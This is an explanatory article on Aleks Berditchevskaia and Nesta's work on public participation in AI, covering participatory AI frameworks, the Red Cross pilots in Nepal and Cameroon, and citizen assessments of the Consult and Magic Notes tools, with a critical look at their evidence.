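# Aleks Berditchevskaia on public participation in building and overseeing AI

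## Who is Aleks Berditchevskaia, and why does she want the public involved in AI?

Aleks Berditchevskaia studies how groups of people can work with artificial intelligence (AI), and how the public can help build, judge and oversee it. She works at the Centre for Collective Intelligence at Nesta, a UK innovation foundation. She has a PhD in neuroscience from Imperial College London and worked in science policy before joining Nesta, according to Nesta's profile page *Aleks Berditchevskaia*. At Nesta, she co-wrote a toolkit for designing collective projects. More than 370 staff in a United Nations Development Programme network have trained on it. In 2019, she also ran a public forecasting contest with BBC Future and the Good Judgement Project. Older Nesta pages list her as principal researcher, while Nesta's project page *Building fairer, more trustworthy artificial intelligence tools in the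 public interest* lists her as insights and engagement lead.

Berditchevskaia comes from the field of collective intelligence, which concerns what many people can know or solve by pooling their information, ideas and judgement, often with the help of technology, as on Wikipedia. Participatory AI means involving people other than the developers, especially users and those affected, in making or overseeing an AI system. AI assurance means checking an AI system and reporting whether people can trust it for a given use. Alignment means making an AI system act on the intentions or values it should serve. Much alignment research concerns training methods, but the term doesn't specify whose values should count, and Berditchevskaia's work bears on that question.

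She first made her case at length in *The Future of Minds and Machines*, which Nesta published in March 2020 and which she wrote with Peter Baeck, the centre's director at the time. They started from a list of more than 150 projects that combined AI with collective intelligence and analysed about 50 of them. Most of the report concerns what AI can do for groups, and Nesta's *A framework for understanding how AI and CI interact* sorts this into four kinds of help:

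- Machines analyse data that many people or sensors produce, as when the farming app OneSoil maps fields and estimates crop health.
- People and machines take turns on a problem. The Early Warning Project sets crowd forecasts beside statistical models to estimate the risk of mass atrocities.
- People and machines work on one task at the same moment, which in 2020 happened mostly in laboratories and games.
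- Machines connect people with each other or with information. Wefarm, a messaging service, passes a farmer's question to the farmers best placed to answer it.

In a 2019 Nesta blog post, Berditchevskaia and Baeck had already listed a fifth kind of interaction that reverses the other four, with groups auditing AI and helping to develop it. They hoped it would lead to tools "more aligned with the public interest". By 2020 this kind of interaction had its own chapter.

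### How groups could improve AI

Nesta's chapter *CI for better AI* opens by pointing out that AI already depends on crowds. Many machine-learning systems learn from examples labelled by people. Some of these people receive small payments on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, while others label examples for free when they prove to a website that they are human. Berditchevskaia and Baeck object to the terms of this work more than to the work itself. Paid labelling rewards individuals for each small task, whereas collective intelligence projects usually state a shared purpose. The chapter cites a 2019 experiment by Bazazi and colleagues in which individual incentives made people conform more and made the group's decisions worse.

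Their most concrete proposal concerns training data. A speech recogniser trained on few speakers with a given accent will tend to misrecognise their speech, and only those speakers can supply the missing recordings. Common Voice, a project of the software organisation Mozilla, asks volunteers to read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings, and publishes the results for anyone to use. Masakhane does related work for African languages. Nesta reported that by January 2020 Common Voice had almost 2,500 hours of speech in 29 languages. According to the same case study, a leading speech system needs up to 10,000 hours of checked recordings, so the volunteers had made some progress but were still far short in most of those languages. Their role was also limited because nobody asked them what speech recognition should be for.

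Open innovation gives outsiders more to decide. Competition platforms such as Kaggle let companies hand hard problems to distant experts, but Nesta's authors complain that such communities rarely try to attract a wider range of entrants. They cite a 2018 contest in Tanzania to analyse drone images as an exception. The organiser, WeRobotics, worked with local universities and the network Black in AI to attract African data scientists, and the winning team adapted an existing neural network to recognise local types of building. Local knowledge plausibly shaped the tool, but it is impossible to tell how much the outreach contributed without a similar contest that lacked it.

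The main example of auditing is iNaturalist, a social network for people who photograph wildlife. An AI model suggests a species for each picture, and users who spot a mistake report it and enter the right name. The correction improves the record, and the model can learn from it. Berditchevskaia and Baeck call this "light-touch auditing". It works partly because knowledgeable people can usually agree on the correct label for a photograph of a beetle. Their other cases involve more judgement. Social workers in Douglas County in the United States, for instance, meet as a team to interpret an algorithm's risk scores for children before acting on them.

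The last strand is diversity among developers. In 2019 Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia analysed 1.3 million articles on AI and found that 13.8 per cent had a female author. Papers with at least one female author used more terms such as fairness, mental health and gender. Nesta's authors infer that the make-up of the profession affects which questions its members ask. The difference could also have a simpler explanation in the fields women work in, since the same study found them more often in applied and social fields than in computer science. Neither explanation shows that mixed teams build systems that work better.

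Berditchevskaia and Baeck want to go beyond error reports to what they call "collaborative governance", in which groups, including the communities an AI system is likely to affect, deliberate about its assumptions, uses and performance throughout its development. The arrangements could range from legally binding partnerships, in which public bodies and companies hold each other to account, to the shared moderation that online communities practise. A binding partnership would give participants far more power, perhaps enough to stop a system, whereas volunteer moderators can usually only soften its effects.

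Berditchevskaia and Baeck want scrutiny at every stage because people who inspect only the outputs come in after developers have made the important choices. Nesta's diagram of the process runs from research design through data collection, model training and testing to deployment and outputs, and marks points where groups could step in. Their examples are decisions about welfare, housing and early release from prison. Suppose a council wants software to rank applicants for housing, and the developers train it to predict which applicants will cost the council least. An auditor who compares predictions with actual costs may find it very accurate. Residents might object that cost was the wrong thing to predict, but that objection would have been most useful before anyone collected the data. Berditchevskaia and Baeck concede that "messy" contributions from outside may slow development.

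### Do diverse groups get better results?

This argument combines two claims. The first is that varied groups find more errors and better solutions. The second is that people affected by a system have a right to a say in it, whether or not their involvement improves it. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second.

On results, Nesta's authors rely partly on studies of workplace teams by Anita Woolley and colleagues, and partly on the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of an average of many guesses to beat most of the individual ones. The arithmetic behind it is exact:

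*squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of their guesses from the group's average*

If the true figure is 100 and two people guess 80 and 120, each is wrong by 20 but their average is right. If they guess 110 and 130, their average is wrong by 20 because both guesses are too high. Variety helps when it spreads errors to both sides of the truth. Adding people whose guesses are just wilder increases both the average individual error and the spread of the guesses, so the group's average may be no more accurate.

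Lu Hong and Scott Page report a bolder result in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each problem solver starts from a candidate solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck. All solvers rate solutions by the same standard. One of them is the best on average, but even that one does not find the best solution from every starting point. Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other kind of solver can make progress. Hong and Page draw a large pool of solvers at random and compare its top performers with a team of the same size picked at random. They prove that the random team does better if the pool and team are large enough. In a very large pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. The random team almost certainly includes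 someone who can get past each of those places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She called the theorem trivial because it compares a team that has every necessary skill with a team of clones. She also argued that randomness produced the benefit that Hong and Page credited to diversity in their computer simulations. Daniel Singer defended the diversity reading in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the result depends on the kind of problem. This finding is more damaging, and to my mind it matters most for policy. When they made the model's problems less random, so that skill carried over from one to the next, teams of the best performers could beat the random teams.

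Studies of real teams also support only a narrower claim. Sujin Horwitz and Irwin Horwitz pooled earlier research in *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (2007) and found that teams with more varied task-related traits, such as professional expertise, tended to perform better, while variety in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity had no significant relationship with performance. Organisers of public panels usually recruit by demographic traits like these, so they cannot assume that a representative panel will solve problems better. Such traits do matter when they come with relevant knowledge, as when a speaker of a rare dialect knows how it sounds or a welfare claimant knows where the application form goes wrong. Common Voice is stronger support for public involvement than the theorem is, because it has a clear link between who takes part and what improves.

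Hong and Page's solvers also agree on what counts as a better solution, and when a crowd guesses a figure, there is a correct answer. People arguing over who should get a council flat first may have neither a shared standard nor a correct answer. If so, the claim about results no longer applies.

### Do affected people have a right to a say?

Support for this has to come from political philosophy, not from measurements of accuracy, because a tenant may have a fair claim to speak about a housing algorithm even if nothing the tenant says makes it more accurate. A common starting point in political philosophy is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some part in making it. Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle, taken strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

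The examples that Berditchevskaia and Baeck choose are easier. Prisons, welfare offices and housing departments hold public power over people who cannot go elsewhere, and officials owe those people reasons for what they do. A sceptic can answer that citizens already have a say through the ministers and councillors they elect. An advocate would then need to show that ordinary politics gives citizens no say in choices such as which software a department buys. Nesta's authors partly answer this by noting that public bodies often lack the resources to scrutinise commercial AI properly. That supports more scrutiny, though expert inspectors could supply some of it. An advocate would also have to specify what kind of say people are owed, since a right to comment is far weaker than a vote or a veto.

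More recently Berditchevskaia has appealed to what the public wants. In November 2025 Nesta and the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,050 UK adults. She and Kathy Peach, by then the centre's director, presented the results in Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*. Asked to choose between two views, 52 per cent of respondents leaned towards requiring a public consultation before the public sector introduces AI, and 20 per cent towards the view that experts are better equipped to decide. When judging a new tool, 46 per cent gave more weight to public support than to money, and 18 per cent gave more weight to money. Peach and Berditchevskaia read this as a preference for "a democratic mandate and legitimacy". The poll shows a demand for consultation, which gives a public body a practical reason to hold one, but it cannot establish that the public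 has a right to be consulted. The forced choice also hides anyone who thinks that experts know more but that officials should still ask the public.

### The recommendations, and what followed

Nesta ended the 2020 report by urging the UK government to put collective intelligence at the core of all its AI policy. Its proposals included requiring companies that sell AI to central government departments to show they had used the principles or methods of collective intelligence. It also wanted two independent bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Data Institute, to join the government's Office for AI in overseeing public audits of public-sector AI. Berditchevskaia and Baeck contrasted the more than £1 billion the government had invested in its AI strategy with the tiny sums for collective intelligence, and predicted that the first major funder to put £10 million into the field would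 have a lasting influence on AI's direction.

Funding on that scale arrived in 2024, when AI4CI's *UKRI Funds Groundbreaking AI Hub to Unlock Collective Intelligence* announced £12 million for the AI for Collective Intelligence hub, a partnership of seven universities and one of nine new AI research hubs. The University of Bath lists the hub as running from February 2024 to January 2029. *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a research strategy as a response to Nesta's 2020 report and quotes both the policy recommendation and the £10 million prediction.

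However, the hub mainly took up the part of the report about AI helping groups. Bullock and colleagues plan work on healthcare, finance, the environment, pandemics and cities, in which AI gathers information from many people and devices and helps them act on it. Governance is a shared theme across these projects. In *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl, De Cremer and colleagues, 2025), the hub's researchers add that such systems should serve marginal members of a group and not disadvantage them. That overlaps with Berditchevskaia's concern for fairness, but a research grant does not change what government departments must ask of their suppliers.

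Berditchevskaia has continued to focus on how the public can oversee AI, but more narrowly. In 2025 she gave a talk titled "AI you can trust - bringing public voices into AI assurance", according to the Computational Climate Action Lab's speaker page, *Aleksandra Berditchevskaia*. In a blog post, she announced trials of a "public-in-the-loop" approach on two tools, one for central government and one for local authorities. Nesta chose deliberative polling for this, a method that polls people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it in groups. The findings go into an AI Social Readiness Advisory Label, a short public summary of what the group thought of one tool and which safeguards it wanted.

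This is a smaller role than the one she and Baeck sketched in 2020. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process*, which she wrote with Peach and Esther Moss, quotes government guidance that human values should enter throughout an AI system's development. But their process begins once there is a tool to assess, and the paper is meant for managers deciding whether and how to use the tool. By then the developers have picked the problem and the model. There are practical reasons to start so late, since a council that buys software built on a large commercial model cannot change how that model was trained.

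The stated purpose has also changed. Nesta's authors begin with low public confidence and present public assessment as a way to find and address people's concerns, so that useful tools can gain their trust. Seeking trust can conflict with giving people a right to a say, because people with a real say must be free to reject a tool, and an agency that mainly wants acceptance will count that rejection as a failure.

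## How can people outside the technical team help to build an AI system?

Berditchevskaia and Baeck argued in 2020 that groups should take part in every stage of AI development, but said little about how a project team would arrange it. In September 2021 Berditchevskaia, Eirini Malliaraki and Kathy Peach proposed a method in Nesta's *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a briefing paper for aid organisations. Aid was a demanding place to start. Although donors and agencies had promised a "participation revolution" in 2016, Elrha, a humanitarian research funder, found that only a third of innovation projects consulted affected communities while developing their product.

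### What participants can do at each stage

The framework divides development into four stages: choosing the problem, collecting data, building the model, and deploying and overseeing it. Future users can propose the problem. For example, doctors started Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and secured the money to develop it with a local innovation team.

At the data stage, people can supply recordings or labels, as Common Voice's volunteers do, and tell developers what is worth measuring. While building Project Jetson, a tool for predicting displacement, United Nations staff interviewed Somali refugees and realised that goat prices changed with the flow of people, so they made those prices a core input.

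While developers build the model, participants can test it for blind spots or help decide what counts as a good result. The research project WeBuildAI did this for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that delivers donated food. Some participants cared most about efficiency and the volunteers' experience, and others about equity. The researchers used small workshops to build models of these preferences.

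After launch, users can report errors, and communities can audit the system or complain about it. Editors of the Spanish-language Wikipedia also had the power to withdraw a system. They audited a content-moderation model that Wikipedia's engineers had developed with them through a process called ORES, and withdrew the model after finding an error.

### Four levels of participation

Berditchevskaia and her co-authors also sort projects by how closely outsiders work with the developers:

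- **Consultation.** People give their views outside the development process, and nobody has to act on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 people over six months to discuss technology such as facial recognition, then passed their recommendations to regulators and developers.
- **Contribution.** People carry out one task that the developers have set. They can change the data or correct the outputs, but not the design. After Hurricane Dorian hit the Bahamas in 2019, emergency volunteers from Montgomery County in the United States checked an AI model's labels on photographs of damage.
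- **Collaboration.** People meet the technical team at several points and can change what the model takes into account or how the team judges it, even if someone else picked the problem. WeBuildAI is the example here.
- **Co-creation**, or co-design. People help to choose the problem and share decisions throughout development, sometimes including oversight afterwards. Sepsis Watch and ORES both count.

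The levels describe working arrangements better than how much power people have. Project Jetson's interviews rank as consultation, yet they provided one of the model's main inputs. Nesta's briefing paper accepts that people can have real influence at any level, and warns that people consulted in this way may not realise their answers will shape an algorithm. The boundaries between levels are also loose. In Zimbabwe, staff of the Muonde Trust, a community research organisation, spent five years building a simulation of local land use with outside researchers. The paper lists the surrounding communities as collaborators in one place and contributors in another.

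The hurricane project also tests the distinction that Berditchevskaia and her co-authors draw between participation and crowd labour, because its volunteers examined photographs through a website for small tasks, much as paid crowdworkers would. They distinguish the two by purpose. In their view, participation should make a tool more useful to its frontline users or improve outcomes for the people it affects, whereas ordinary crowd labour serves whoever already holds power. Payment doesn't separate the two, since some participatory projects pay community members for their expertise. But purpose is harder to check than payment, and a company could describe almost any labelling job as helping its users.

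The paper's five design questions are more practical: who defines the process and what counts as success, whose participation the project needs, what the participation is for, how participants will be rewarded, and how the project will close. The last question covers what happens to the data, who evaluates the participation and whether anyone reports back to those who took part. Whoever defines success holds most of the power. If developers have already defined it, participants cannot change that decision, even in a well-run consultation with careful recruitment and fair rewards.

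### How deep does participation usually go?

Berditchevskaia, Malliaraki and Peach found "almost no examples" of directly affected communities acting as co-creators at any stage of model development. Technical teams usually co-created with the people who would operate the tool. The Sepsis Watch team, for example, included doctors, nurses, managers and IT staff but no patients. Co-creation also takes a long time, between two and a half and five years in the paper's cases. In Nesta's *Introducing collective crisis intelligence*, Berditchevskaia and two colleagues add that people in the middle of a disaster may be hard to reach or in no state to attend workshops.

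Fernando Delgado and colleagues reached a similar view of the wider field in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), after analysing published projects and interviewing 12 researchers and practitioners. Their scale runs from consulting stakeholders to letting them own the design, and most projects sat towards the consulting end. Emma Kallina, Thomas Bohné and Jatinder Singh surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). They found that firms mostly involve stakeholders for commercial reasons such as customer value and legal compliance. In the aid sector, ICTworks was still urging in *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (2026) that communities shape how tools are built and governed, "not just supply training data". The pattern that Nesta described in 2021 seems to have lasted.

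They don't expect participation to fix everything. They also call for regulation across the aid sector, stronger privacy protection and new ways to govern data, and they don't address places where networks are too fragile to run AI reliably.

### Nepal: which supplies does a household need?

Nesta tried out its framework with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon in 2021 and 2022. Berditchevskaia, Peach and the data scientist Isabel Stewart describe both trials in Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response*.

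The Nepalese tool, NFRI-Predict, estimates which non-food relief items, such as blankets, soap and buckets, a household will find essential after a flood. Red Cross staff enter the household's location, size, housing material and other details. The tool then gives a likelihood for each item, which could guide stockpiling before a disaster or rationing after one. The team trained it on a new survey, in which Red Cross volunteers asked more than 3,000 households in two districts to rate 22 items. They used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. They chose it because people can inspect the weights.

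Red Cross staff from the community engagement and disaster teams helped to define the problem. District staff and volunteers, local officials and residents joined later workshops, where they ranked possible inputs and discussed how to judge the tool. *Collective Crisis Intelligence* (2022), by the two Red Cross societies and their innovation centre, the IFRC Solferino Academy, puts workshop attendance in Nepal at over 1,000. Nesta lists only a handful of workshops, each with 3 to 33 people, so the larger figure probably measures something else.

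The clearest change participants made was removing ethnicity from the model's inputs. Nesta reports that the new version was equally accurate, but in its bias audit the team found that the model was worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two ethnic groups. Leaving out ethnicity may respect people's wishes and still serve some of them badly, because the model can then learn a group's preferences only through clues such as location. Participants had good reason to worry about a relief agency sorting households by ethnicity, but the team still needed to check results for each group.

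Nesta measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of items the model called essential that households also called essential) with recall (the share of households' essential items that the model found):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The model scored 0.91 for health and sanitary items and 0.86 for housing and clothing. These figures overstate how well it worked, because many respondents rated most items essential and the model often missed the exceptions. If households rated 85 per cent of items essential, a rule that labelled every item essential would have a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 score of 0.92 without using any information about the household.

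The Nepal Red Cross already follows that rule, since its current process treats every item as essential. Nesta takes this as a reason to worry less about the error, because a household that receives an unneeded bucket is no worse off than before. It is also a reason to doubt the tool's value, which depends on identifying items a household can do without. The likelihoods might still help staff to rank items when supplies run short, but the F1 score doesn't measure that.

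For the evaluation, 22 Red Cross staff in Kathmandu, working in eight groups, compared the tool with current practice in imagined emergencies. Six groups rated the tool higher for matching communities' needs and for serving the most vulnerable, and five thought it would speed up distribution. Staff in the mountain district of Mustang also preferred it, but said they would use it only if the team retrained it on data from their own district, a reasonable condition since neither surveyed district was in the mountains. Staff gave their ratings after a workshop with the tool's developers, and based them on what they expected rather than on results from handing out supplies.

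Nesta places the project at the level of collaboration because participants met the technical team at several stages. That level fits the staff and the residents who came to workshops, but most of the 3,000 households only answered a survey, which is the level of contribution.

### Cameroon: answering rumours about COVID-19

Report and Respond was a French-language text-message tool for Red Cross volunteers. A volunteer who heard a rumour about COVID-19 would text it in, a model would match it to one of eight categories, and the volunteer would receive a suggested reply. A second model grouped unfamiliar rumours so that staff could spot new ones.

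Thirty volunteers from the towns of Kribi and Tibati tried out designs, and 24 took part in the evaluation workshops. In the capital, Yaoundé, five staff members worked on the data and the replies. They checked the labels on 530 comments in three categories from an existing Red Cross dataset, with at least three people reading each comment. Two or more readers rejected the label on 130 comments, almost a quarter, and the team used the other 400 to train the model. Participation clearly improved the data, because the developers in London would have had trouble noticing those mistakes.

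The same job went wrong when 11 volunteers tried a simpler version on their phones after a short briefing. In a random sample of 50 comments, 40 had wrong labels, and the team couldn't use the results. Red Cross staff blamed boredom or technical trouble, while Nesta thought the volunteers might also have misunderstood the purpose. Although contribution looks like the easiest level to organise, the volunteers' knowledge of the communities was little use without a workable tool and someone to explain the task.

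Staff also wrote new rumours to test the model. Its F1 score was 0.75 on these, down from 0.86 on the original test data, and it could rarely give two labels to a rumour that belonged in two categories, as real rumours often do. In Nesta's *Putting the power of AI into local hands*, Peach and Berditchevskaia credit volunteers with finding this fault, but the full account of the trial credits the staff. The team left the repair for a future version, so participants had identified a fault but had not changed the tool. Performance also varied between categories, from about 92 per cent for the belief that people were making money from the disease to 58 per cent for the belief that the disease was real.

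Seventeen volunteers in six groups then compared the tool with their paper-based system. All six groups expected faster responses, five expected to meet communities' needs better, and five trusted the tool at least as much as the current process. In a separate survey, all 24 volunteers, including those who didn't fully understand how the tool worked, agreed that people should trust computers to help them understand community feedback. Nesta treats the high trust as promising but admits that it can't tell what produced it. Trust from people who don't understand a tool is weak evidence that the tool is trustworthy, especially when the model gets some kinds of rumour wrong so often.

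Nesta calls this project collaboration too. The label suits the staff, who shaped the training data and exposed a fault, and roughly suits the volunteers who tested designs. The failed labelling exercise was contribution. Only Red Cross staff and volunteers attended the workshops. The people who would receive the replies took part only through feedback the Red Cross had already collected, so the trial had the same gap that Berditchevskaia and her co-authors had found in others' projects.

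Participants in both countries were also less cautious than the technologists who usually set the standards. They preferred a good-enough tool to a perfect one, provided it improved on current practice. Involving affected people therefore doesn't necessarily lead to stricter limits on AI.

### What happened after the prototypes?

Neither tool seems to have gone into regular use. Deployment and oversight were outside the scope of both trials, so nobody tested the stage at which participants might have withdrawn a tool. According to the IFRC Solferino Academy, in June 2022 the Nepal Red Cross said it would adopt the project's recommendations in its manual on relief items, and the Cameroon Red Cross said it was working to bring the method into other projects. These plans concerned the project's lessons more than its software. The funder's page on the closed project, Elrha's *Collective Crisis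 Intelligence for Frontline Responders*, mentions prototypes but no later use.

The trials suggest some reasons. The Cameroon Red Cross had no permanent staff able to develop AI models and no system for maintaining the data. In both countries, negotiating access to existing data took months, and local staff sometimes couldn't say what a dataset contained because nobody had documented it.

Nesta later looked at the wider field of tools that combine AI with information from communities in a crisis. According to Nesta's *How to drive adoption of community crisis intelligence*, aid organisations and governments have adopted or scaled only "a handful" of them. Nesta blames low awareness, worries about AI's risks, too few proven cases and established organisations' resistance to change. Proven cases are scarce partly because agencies want evidence from real emergencies before they adopt a tool,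 but that evidence can only come from tools that someone has adopted.

Nesta responded by finding the users first. *AI can change the humanitarian sector* describes an accelerator programme in the Philippines that Nesta worked on with two humanitarian organisations and an innovation specialist between September and December 2024. Nineteen networks, representing more than 1,600 non-governmental organisations, chose the lack of good data on communities' needs as their shared problem and promised to adopt a solution if it met criteria they had helped to write. This gives local organisations more control over the problem and the definition of success than the Red Cross trials did. Nesta was still looking for funders when it published the plan.

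## What happened when members of the public judged particular AI tools?

The Red Cross trials in Nepal and Cameroon ended before anyone had to decide whether to use the tools in practice. For her next projects, Berditchevskaia and her colleagues took tools that developers had already built, explained them to people who might be affected, and asked those people whether an organisation should use the tools and on what conditions.

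### A first attempt in Antakya

In August 2024 Nesta's centre began work on an AI Safety Label for aid organisations. The label would combine a technical review of a tool, a check on whether the organisation could run it responsibly, and the views of affected communities. Berditchevskaia and three colleagues describe the first trial in Nesta's *How to manage AI risks*.

In November 2024 they went to Antakya, a city in southern Türkiye where earthquakes had reportedly brought down more than 80 per cent of buildings the year before. The Red Cross had developed a tool, Automated Damage Assessment, that identifies damaged buildings in satellite images. Over two workshops, 24 residents watched short animations about the tool and its limitations, questioned an expert, discussed the tool and voted. The residents weighed faster, safer damage assessment against the risk that the tool would underestimate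 damage and so cause aid to be distributed unfairly.

By the end, 22 of the 24 participants (92 per cent) were positive about using the tool in a future disaster. They prioritised staff training and monitoring of the tool's effects as safeguards. They also compared the tool with the people who do the job now. Responders are often local, and participants pointed out that someone who has just lived through an earthquake may not assess damage accurately.

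Berditchevskaia and her colleagues conclude that people in a disaster zone can discuss AI meaningfully and don't simply refuse it. Two workshops show that such a discussion is possible, but 24 people are too few to show what the rest of Antakya thinks. The technical evaluation on the prototype label also came from the Red Cross, which had built the tool. The aid workers Nesta consulted liked the idea, but didn't expect their organisations to sign up unless donors strongly backed it or the big agencies went first.

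### How the UK assessments work

Nesta then adapted the method for the UK public sector and named it the AI Social Readiness process. Nesta tried it on two tools in 2025, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. An assessment has five steps:

1. An independent AI expert reviews the tool against a standard list of risks, such as inaccuracy, unfair outcomes and threats to privacy. The developer supplies most of the information.
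2. Nesta turns the review into short videos. Its own staff, an AI expert and the developer check the scripts for accuracy and balance.
3. Groups of about eight people meet for about 210 minutes, online or in person. After a first poll they learn about AI in general, then about the public service and the tool. They hold nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes each, answer more polls along the way, and finish with questions that repeat some of the first ones.
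4. Nesta combines the poll results and looks for recurring themes in the transcripts, partly with the help of AI.
5. Nesta publishes the label, which gives five "public confidence ratings", the main concerns and advice on safeguards. The full report includes a reply from the developer.

A recruitment agency finds the participants, and each receives £70 for an online session or £90 for an in-person one. This process is consultation, one of the four levels of participation Nesta set out in 2021.

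### Consult: sorting replies to the government

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a technical team inside the UK government, built Consult to sort the public's replies to government consultations into themes. Officials decide which themes to keep. Berditchevskaia, Peach and Moss report in Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* that 144 people in 18 groups assessed Consult in May and June 2025.

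Sixty per cent felt positive about the tool and 18 per cent felt negative. But only 42 per cent were comfortable with the level of risk, while 34 per cent were not. Nesta's summary says most people were comfortable with this use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 42 per cent figure.

More than three-quarters of participants were still concerned about manipulation, where someone feeds a system misleading material to distort its results, after hearing what i.AI planned to do about it. One participant called the plans for limiting environmental harm "wishful thinking". Many groups disliked the tool's reliance on a model from OpenAI, a US company. They also asked whether using AI might change how many people reply to consultations, and which people, which a test of the software's accuracy wouldn't show.

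Nesta based its recommendations on these discussions. It asked i.AI to strengthen protection against manipulation, explore other models and assess the cost of running the tool. It advised departments to tell the public when they use AI, record how they chose the themes, and have people check more of the replies on sensitive or local subjects.

### Magic Notes: writing up social workers' meetings

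Magic Notes, made by the social enterprise Beam, records a social worker's meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary, which the social worker corrects before it goes into the case file. In September and October 2025, 101 members of the public met in 13 groups to assess the tool, and 36 people receiving social care met in another five. The results are in Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*.

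Members of the public rated Magic Notes well above Consult on every measure:

| Share of the public who, after discussion, … | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| felt positive about the tool's use | 60% | 83% |
| thought it would benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| valued its benefits | 71% | 87% |
| thought the benefits outweighed the risks | 45% | 74% |
| were comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |

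Among the care users, 75 per cent felt positive. The ratings may be high partly because people thought badly of the existing services. Only 13 per cent of the public group were satisfied with the current social care process, and 27 per cent of the Consult participants were satisfied with consultations.

Participants also gave a lot of weight to pilot studies in which 93 per cent of social workers valued Magic Notes and wanted to keep it. The information Nesta gave participants came mainly from surveys and interviews in councils' pilots and from tests by Beam's own engineers. An independent expert reviewed this material, but a review can't replace tests that nobody had run. Social workers can report that a tool saves time without knowing how often its summaries leave out something important.

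The public group worried most about inaccuracy, which concerned 47 per cent of them. People expected trouble with strong accents and doubted that overworked staff would check every summary. One participant asked, "are they actually going to check the notes?" Nesta's videos had already introduced over-reliance as a risk, but participants were right to dwell on it. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a study of AI transcription based on 39 social workers in 17 councils. It found that checking varied and that councils' evaluations focused on efficiency, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

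Participants wanted managers to make spot checks and councils to have clear rules for when someone refuses to be recorded. They thought the tool might be unsuitable for meetings about abuse. They disagreed about privacy. Councils typically delete the recordings after 30 to 60 days, which reassured some people, but several groups wanted councils to keep them longer in case someone needed them as evidence.

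The care users' groups were more likely to mention mistakes in the notes that social workers already take by hand. They wanted people like themselves to help test the tool and review its summaries. A demographically balanced panel can lack this relevant experience, and the opinion polls alone would have missed it.

### What did the developers agree to change?

Nesta reports that both developers accepted all the recommendations. i.AI promised a red-teaming exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and said it would keep testing other companies' models. It aimed to publish what its tools cost to run, and said analysing one recent consultation had cost less than £240 in fees to OpenAI. Beam was developing extra training for social workers who were already using the tool. It was also looking into a secure website where people could read the notes about them.

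It is hard to tell how much of this the participants caused. i.AI wrote that the process had confirmed many decisions it was already taking, and Beam wrote that it had often been working on the same things in parallel. In several recommendations, participants asked a developer only to "explore" or "consider" something, which is easy to accept. The developers were more guarded when participants asked for more. i.AI said it would involve the public if Consult began to change how people contribute to consultations, but otherwise it would work with its users in government. Beam left it to the social worker to decide whether a vulnerable person can consent, and pointed out that staff can dictate notes after a meeting instead of recording it.

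Better evidence of influence would be a change that the developer had not already planned and that took substantial money or effort. Neither reply contains a clear example. Nesta's project page records that the developers accepted the recommendations, but not what they did next.

### How much can 137 people tell us?

Nesta found no statistically significant differences between the poll answers of care users and those of the general public. That sounds like agreement, but the samples were too small to show it. The gap between 83 and 75 per cent is 8 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically vary by chance between samples of this size, is:

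*√(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 101 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points*

The gap is about one standard error, and it would have to be about two to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from care users being 24 points less positive than the public to 8 points more positive. The true gap would have to be about 23 points for a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The two groups may well agree, but care users could also be much more doubtful than the public.

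Even this calculation is generous, because it treats every participant as independent. People who spend three and a half hours at the same table hear the same arguments and influence one another, so their answers tend to become more alike. The usual correction shrinks the sample:

*effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups)*

If answers within each group had a correlation of 0.1, a modest figure chosen here for illustration, the 101 members of the public would provide about as much information as 60 independent people, and the 36 care users about as much as 22. The standard error of the gap would rise to about 10 points. Nesta compared the two samples with linear mixed-effects models, which can allow for this clustering, but no model can estimate the gap very precisely with only five groups of care users.

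The percentages aren't national estimates either. Nesta describes its main samples as broadly reflective of the UK population, but 22 per cent of the Magic Notes participants came from the North East of England, which has about 4 per cent of the UK's people. Newcastle, in the North East, was one of the three workshop cities. None of these participants gave Wales or Northern Ireland as their region.

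Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report For the AI tool 'Consult'* (2025) links to a pre-registration, a plan that researchers file in a public archive before they collect data. Pre-registration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results, but it can't make a small sample more precise or replace a comparison group.

### Did taking part make people more trusting?

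The share of participants who trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 34 per cent before the Consult sessions to 45 per cent afterwards. In the Magic Notes trial, it rose from 46 to 58 per cent among the public and care users combined. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Social Readiness* describes the Consult rise as statistically significant, along with rises in people's comfort with public-sector AI and in their belief that it will benefit society.

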